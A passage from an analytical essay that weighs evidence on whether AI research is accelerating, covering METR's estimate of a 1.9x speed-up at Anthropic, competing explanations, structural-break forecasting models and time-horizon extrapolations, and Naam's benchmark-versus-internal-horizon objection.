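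The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical noise.

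When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also saw unpublished evidence from Anthropic. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

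The figure for AI's share is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, a major alternative explanation, was not the cause. But outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR says it found most informative. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

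That percentage also applies to the pace in autumn 2026, not to the break itself. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's coding figures fit this order of events. Lines of code per engineer grew even faster in 2026, when models began to work independently for longer, and by the second quarter they were at eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this measure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

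A newer public model also scored above the older trend. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, scores would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by then, so Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead. One score is not enough to tell whether the pace has changed or the level has jumped.

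### One break per company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned the AI-driven explanation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024. On the ECI, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI sped up by about 2x and pulled ahead, so for a while its trend was almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic also sped up by about 2x, in late 2025. It had been slightly faster than OpenAI before their speedups, so its new pace is also faster, and it caught up.

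Each company therefore shows one doubling of pace. If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

By the same argument, the record could look smooth even if every company's progress had a sudden break. In the example below, company A improves by 8 points a year until year 2 and by 16 afterwards. Company B improves by 10 points a year until year 3 and by 20 afterwards.

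| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 108 | 116 | 132 | 148 | 164 | 180 |
| Company B | 98 | 108 | 118 | 128 | 148 | 168 | 188 |
| Best score | 100 | 108 | 118 | 132 | 148 | 168 | 188 |
| Gain in best score | | 8 | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

The leading company changes several times, and the yearly gain in the best score rises almost steadily from 8 to 20 points. A quadratic fits the best scores to within one point in every year. Its sum of squared errors is 1.7, compared with 5.5 for the best line with a single kink. An analyst who kept only record-setting models would conclude that progress was accelerating smoothly. The quadratic reaches 302 when extended to year 10, while company B, still gaining 20 points a year, reaches only 268.

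Fitting each company separately avoids this mistake but leaves fewer readings for each trend, and nostalgebraist describes the real data as sparse and noisy.

The timing weakens the argument. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before Anthropic's own break. OpenAI's speed-up came at about the same time as its first reasoning model, or before it. For the comparison to hold, Anthropic must have started large-scale reinforcement learning well after it started training reasoning models. That is possible, and it is consistent with METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration. It is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration.

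OpenAI's pretraining is another example of how catching up can look like a break. After February 2026, the loss in Cotra and Denain's fit fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it had not been able to exploit. If so, the fast decline should end when the backlog runs out.

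Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR found no corresponding break in overall capabilities, as measured by the ECI and METR's own capability index. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so scores can rise without much change in pretraining loss. A sharp break in one factor behind AI progress therefore need not appear in measures of overall capability.

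### A jump or a change of slope since October 2025

The speed-up at Anthropic could also be a jump. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, from a family of models larger than its Opus series. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates from benchmark scores that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success would be about six hours, which would be six months of progress in two months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was on trend or slightly below it by the same measure.

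A jump within a short record can make a fitted line much steeper, as in OpenAI's early record of training compute. If readings are spread evenly over a year and the level jumps by J points halfway through, the slope of the best-fitting straight line increases by 1.5 × J points a year. The AECI has been rising at about 29 points a year, so METR's ratio of 1.9 implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. A jump of about 9 points in April 2026 could produce the whole difference without any lasting change in pace.

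The unreleased internal models are evidence against a single step at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support such a step with no other change. But the internal models continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump and a steeper slope together also fit well. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. If the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow researchers time to make use of the model, the ratio is 1.69. Allowing for a jump therefore removes roughly a quarter of the extra pace that METR found, though dprkay also left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models.

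The chart may contain fewer independent readings than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. The rate of progress also differs between model families. Without Mythos, the remaining models improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. These rates cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is training the smaller models on Mythos's outputs, which would be another temporary boost.

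dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x. A rising pace of this kind is what AI-driven acceleration predicts. But dprkay adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

### The AI Futures Project's interpretation

The AI Futures Project treats the speed-up as the beginning of AI-driven acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone now speeds progress up to 1.7 times its historical rate. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x to the historical rate of 1 gives about the same number, 1.72. The estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all the forecasters moved their predictions earlier.

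The result surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo, who made their most aggressive forecast, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. Either their forecasting model was wrong about how soon AI would help, or METR's guess about the cause is too high. The low prior probability is a reason to take the latter seriously, particularly when most of the evidence is secret. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong, and they were still looking for the reason when they published.

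Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each used to contribute 1 unit a year and compute still does, doubling the total from 2 to 4 requires 3 units from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

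Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of algorithmic progress proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

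The match is encouraging but doesn't strongly confirm the explanation, because self-reported gains are unreliable and the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration. If a late expansion of reinforcement learning caused most of it, a tenfold gain for researchers would not be needed to explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

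*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of this analysis.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Anthropic's pace over the next year should help distinguish between the possible causes. A rising pace would favour AI-driven acceleration. A falling pace would favour reinforcement learning, which dprkay thinks already takes such a large share of training compute that it may be impossible to double again. If the pace stays at 29 AECI points a year, the result would be ambiguous, because AI assistance could be growing just fast enough to offset harder problems. If the pace climbs evenly from 29 to 58 points a year over the next twelve months, scores will be only 3.6 points above the steady trend after six months, within the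 usual error of a single score, but 14.5 points above it after a year.

OpenAI offers a cleaner test because its models already began improving faster in 2024. Its researchers also use AI agents, so if AI is driving the acceleration, OpenAI's trend should eventually show a second break. If Anthropic just adopted the method behind OpenAI's 2024 speedup later, OpenAI would not be expected to speed up again. Analysts would have to look at OpenAI's models separately, because a change in which company leads can change the slope of the combined trend.

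The dates of internal releases could also help identify the cause. If AI assistance is responsible, progress should speed up some time after researchers get each much stronger model. dprkay expects a longer delay for pretraining, perhaps three to six months, than for later training. A break that came before researchers had the stronger model would need another cause.

The most direct evidence would be a monthly record of how Anthropic divided its training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can expand reinforcement learning without increasing the total by moving compute from pretraining. A large shift toward reinforcement learning in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation. METR saw figures for each area of training, but the public cannot tell whether they show such a shift.

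## What each model predicts

A piecewise-exponential forecast of time horizons needs a starting point and a doubling time. A smooth superexponential forecast also needs the rate at which the doubling time shrinks. The two forecasts can agree closely for a year and later differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Four forecasts from one starting point

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and extends it at each of METR's three doubling times, for models released since 2019, 2023 and 2024. It also includes a hyperbolic curve whose first doubling takes 131 days and each later doubling 10% less time than the one before.

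| Trend | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196-day doubling | 19 hours | 70 hours | 256 hours | June 2030 |
| 131-day doubling | 37 hours | 254 hours | 1,750 hours | December 2028 |
| 131 days, then 10% shorter each time | 46 hours | 1,130 hours | 777,000 hours | January 2028 |
| 89-day doubling | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | 27,000 hours | December 2027 |

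By the earlier formula S = D/f, the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, so it reaches infinity in June 2029. The number of doublings it has completed after t days is

n = ln(1 − t/1310) / ln 0.9

After one year the curve gives 3.10 doublings, compared with 2.79 for constant 131-day doubling, so it is only 1.24x ahead. Its lead grows to 4.5x after two years and 440x after three. Constant 89-day doubling is 2.5x ahead of 131-day doubling after one year, but only 15x ahead after three.

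At first, which regime the forecaster thinks is current matters more than the shape of the trend. A faster regime gains a constant number of doublings on a slower one each year, here 1.3. The curve's lead starts near zero and grows roughly with the square of time, then faster. The curve overtakes the 89-day line in February 2028, and from then on the shape of the trend matters most.

The first year of the forecasts has passed, so we can make a first check against the working-week horizon that the press reported from the update by Kinniment and colleagues. That horizon, 40 hours, falls between the 37 hours predicted by the 131-day line and the 46 hours predicted by the curve, which differ by much less than the measurement error. The other two forecasts fit less well, each off by a factor of about two, but one reading from a new set of tasks isn't enough to exclude them.

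The 10% is also a guess. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the curve gives 41 hours for November 2026 and reaches infinity in January 2033. With 20%, it gives 67 hours and reaches infinity in September 2027. These forecasts differ by less than a factor of two after a year, but the dates when they reach infinity are more than five years apart. The 5% and 10% curves don't differ by a factor of two until well into 2027.

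### What a 400-year task would mean

The hyperbolic curve predicts a horizon of almost 400 working years for November 2028. It is unclear what a horizon that long would mean in practice. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months involves collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do that person's whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish these possibilities.

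Cotra argues that horizons could still rise sharply because very few year-long tasks seem to be indivisible. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can be split into parts, and a project that takes years of work nearly always is. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project and assign the parts to others, and together they might complete projects of almost any size.

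Cotra doubts this will work completely. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But if such splitting works for many projects, horizons measured in one person's working time would start to grow superexponentially at around the lengths models are reaching now. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would grow more slowly for tasks that are easy to divide.

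This differs from Kokotajlo's argument about missing skills because the acceleration would come from the unit of measurement. A forecaster could expect the plotted curve to shoot upwards without expecting the underlying technology to improve faster.

### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

The three straight-line forecasts assume that the current regime continues. That assumption fits badly with a changepoint model, because an analyst who believes the pace changed suddenly in 2024 has a reason to expect it to change again.

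*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) shows how to include future breaks in a forecast. It assumes that the parameters of every regime come from one common distribution, whose centre and spread are estimated from the regimes seen so far. The forecast averages over futures in which the last regime continues and futures in which one or more breaks occur, with each new regime's parameters drawn from the common distribution. The further ahead the forecast, the less weight the last regime gets.

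They tested this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Using monthly data from 1947 to 1997, they found six breaks, then forecast the next 60 months from December 1997. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that do not model breaks. Rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the predicted range two thirds of the time when the forecast assumed no new breaks, but never when it allowed for them.

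Pesaran and colleagues expect a no-break forecast to work well if the last regime is long and another break is unlikely, and to do badly if it reaches far ahead or the last break was recent. Forecasts of AI trends usually have both problems. They also have fewer past regimes to draw on. Time horizons have had perhaps two, while the Treasury bill forecast had seven interest-rate regimes from which to infer something about an eighth.

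With so few regimes, the forecast depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the next slope. Suppose breaks arrive with a hazard of λ a year, and each multiplies the slope by a random factor that averages m. In a short time dt, the chance of a break is λ × dt, and a break changes the expected slope by (m − 1) times its current value. The expected slope therefore grows exponentially from its starting value g₀:

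expected slope = g₀ × exp(λ(m − 1)t)

Adding up this slope over time gives the double-exponential curve from the earlier comparison. So a model made only of straight segments and sudden breaks can predict, on average, the same smooth acceleration as the other model.

Suppose instead that each new slope is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution with mean μ, as in the Treasury bill model. The old slope survives until time t with probability exp(−λt), so

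expected slope = μ + (g₀ − μ) × exp(−λt)

This expected slope settles at μ. If the current pace is faster than usual, the model predicts a slowdown.

*Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) makes a third assumption, that each regime's parameters equal the previous regime's plus a random change that averages zero. The expected slope therefore stays the same, while the uncertainty around it keeps growing.

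The table applies all three models to a trend that now rises by 2.8 doublings a year (a doubling time of about 131 days), with a hazard of 20% a year. The entries are expected slopes in doublings a year.

| Assumption about the next slope | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old slope multiplied by 1.5 on average | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Old slope plus a change averaging zero | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
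| Fresh draw with a mean of 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

After ten years, the first assumption implies a doubling time of about 48 days and the last one about 173 days. Data from the current regime do not favour either assumption.

These are averages, and the actual trend may not follow them. At a hazard of 20% a year, three years without a break are slightly more likely than not, so the most likely path over that period is a straight line even when the average path bends upwards. Averaging can also produce acceleration when speed-ups and slowdowns are equally common and equally large in proportion. If each break is equally likely to double the slope or halve it, the average factor is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so the expected slope keeps rising indefinitely.

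Averaging the horizons instead of their logarithms gives fast growth even more weight. If a horizon is equally likely to double 8 or 12 times, the average is 10 doublings, or 1,024 times the starting value, but the average of the two resulting horizons is 2,176 times the starting value. A forecaster who reports a mean in hours will therefore seem to expect faster growth than one who reports a median, even if they agree on every probability.

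### What past changes in training compute suggest

Training compute has had at least one speed-up and one slowdown, so it offers a small test of these assumptions. In 2019, a forecaster could see from OpenAI's data that compute had risen by about 0.5 doublings a year before 2012 and 3.5 afterwards, so one break in about 60 years had multiplied the slope by seven. If the forecaster assumed that breaks would keep coming at that rate and that each would also multiply the slope by seven, the formula would give an expected slope of 7.0 doublings a year by 2026. If each break instead drew a new slope from a distribution centred on 2.0, the average of the two known slopes, the expected slope would be 3.3.

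Frontier compute has grown by a little over 2 doublings a year since its slowdown around 2018. The fresh-draw model's forecast was much closer to this, and was off mainly because one break in 60 years made another seem unlikely. The average of the two old slopes was very close to the new one, though some of that is luck, since two slopes are so small a sample.

The compute record counts against assuming that every break is a speed-up, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities. Money and hardware limit how fast compute can grow, and an unusually fast regime uses them up. With capabilities, one speed-up could make the next more likely if AI speeds up its own development, and neither a constant hazard nor a fresh draw allows for that.

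More data would not necessarily settle which assumption is right. Koop and Potter applied their model, which leaves the number of breaks open, to 59 years of quarterly US data (236 readings). Their published results imply more breaks than earlier studies had found and resemble a model in which the parameters drift a little every quarter. Depending on the prior, the average number of regimes ranged from 12 to 78 for GDP growth and from 87 to 191 for inflation. With a record of only 20 frontier AI models, the results would depend even more on the prior.

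### Forecasts of a return to the old pace

Some forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, expected the fast regime to end soon, but the slowdown has not happened so far. In August 2025, Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of 170 days. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1 to about 24 hours by late November 2026, well short of a 40-hour working week. Reaching 40 hours by then requires a doubling time of about 135 days, the pace he had measured for 2025.

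The early 2026 forum post predicted that growth would start slowing that year and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, as reinforcement learning ran out of room to expand. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

The 2026 part of that forecast looks wrong. If the trend had returned to its long-run pace right after Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon would have been about 19 hours by November 2026, less than half of what the press reported. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days. A full return in 2027 is still possible.

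The same author also predicted that, without the slowdown, horizons would reach about six months by early 2028. That might be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, and progress would then accelerate further. METR estimates that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, when horizons were closer to a week. If that estimate is right, this speedup came more than a year early and at a much shorter horizon. Forecasts that tie faster research to a particular time horizon may therefore be unreliable even when horizons follow the predicted trend.

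Cotra's two forecasts for 2026 show how much depends on the choice of regime. In January, her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The median is close to the 22 hours that 196-day doubling gives. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could still measure them, which is close to the 122 hours that 89-day doubling gives.

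A working week by November is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. So far the first forecast has been too low and the second too high, though the newest models may raise the figure before the year ends. She changed her forecast partly because of the 12-hour estimate, though she did not take it literally, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It solved only four of them reliably.

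### The AI Futures Project's superexponential forecasts

The best-known superexponential forecast was at first too high. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included a graph of horizons at 80% success. When GPT-5 came out that August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous record of 20. A commenter replied that the graph's superexponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times as long, and called this strong evidence against the model.

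The line was too high. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio was similar for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon at the end of the year was about an hour at most. But this is evidence only against that particular curve, because one with the same shape and a smaller f, or a later start, would have passed the same test.

For the same reason, changing only how superexponential the growth is can shift the later model's predicted dates by more than 20 years. A model this flexible is hard to refute with horizon data, and its central forecast depends largely on the modellers' judgement.

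The forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. On 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

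They used several methods, which give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up from AI by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
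| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line result is the most informative for comparing shapes because it still gives 2027 even though it assumes that AI progress stays at its recent, faster pace. Over such a short period, the forecast depends mainly on how fast progress is now, as in the first year of the worked example. Someone who rejects superexponential growth but accepts METR's estimate of the current pace would reach almost the same date.

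The earliest date depends on how Lifland and colleagues used that estimate. They ran their model many times and kept only the rare runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x by November 2026, which treats 1.7x as a precise measurement. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI's contribution would be only about 1.24x if it still caused 80% of the increase.

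A Bayesian update would weight every run by how well it agreed with METR's uncertain estimate. The slower runs were far more common before the update, so many of them would keep some weight, and the median would probably be later than February 2027. Adding a second condition, a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, already made the predictions slower because it removed runs in which progress accelerated especially fast.

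None of these dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't yet be scored. So far, one forecast has overestimated how fast horizons would grow in 2025, and one model of AI-driven research has apparently underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

### Naam's objection

All these extrapolations rest on benchmarks or on METR's estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does research tasks inside the two companies. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 110 in both cases.

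For the best models available on 1 September 2026, his conversion from the ECI gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

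Naam explains the gap by saying that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, while real research is messier. METR largely agrees about the level. It compares a two-hour task in its set to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has also found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when the result is scored automatically. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a gap of 33 or 41 times between two kinds of work is not unusual.

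Hong (2026) describes a similar weakness in the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam has added responses to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert into horizons. His figure of 26.7 hours looks high. If METR's 50% horizon is now about 40 hours, an 80% horizon four or five times shorter would be 8 to 10 hours. But even 8 hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a better conversion would only narrow the gap.

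Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures, and he criticises its redactions in METR's report. Outsiders cannot check this objection until Anthropic publishes more.

The third concerns impossible tasks, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks that researchers give an AI are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's success curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes, reaches 94% at about 4 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but real work includes them, and human researchers would fail at them too.

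The choice of success rate also affects Naam's claim about growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), one of his sources, estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that improvement equals about 1.5 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every 4.7 months, which is close to METR's pace for models since 2023. A flatter curve would imply even faster growth. The time horizon can therefore grow slowly at 80% success while growing fast at 50%.

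Researchers may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, even if those tasks take people the same amount of time. Internal success rates would then understate the improvement, a problem that a fixed benchmark does not have.

Forecasts depend more on how fast horizons in real research grow than on how far they trail benchmark horizons. If research horizons are 33 times shorter but grow equally fast, they trail by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 110 days. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon would have to double 7.6 times to go from 12 minutes to a 40-hour week. That would take 2.3 years at 110 days per doubling, but 4.6 years if horizons in real work grow only half as fast.
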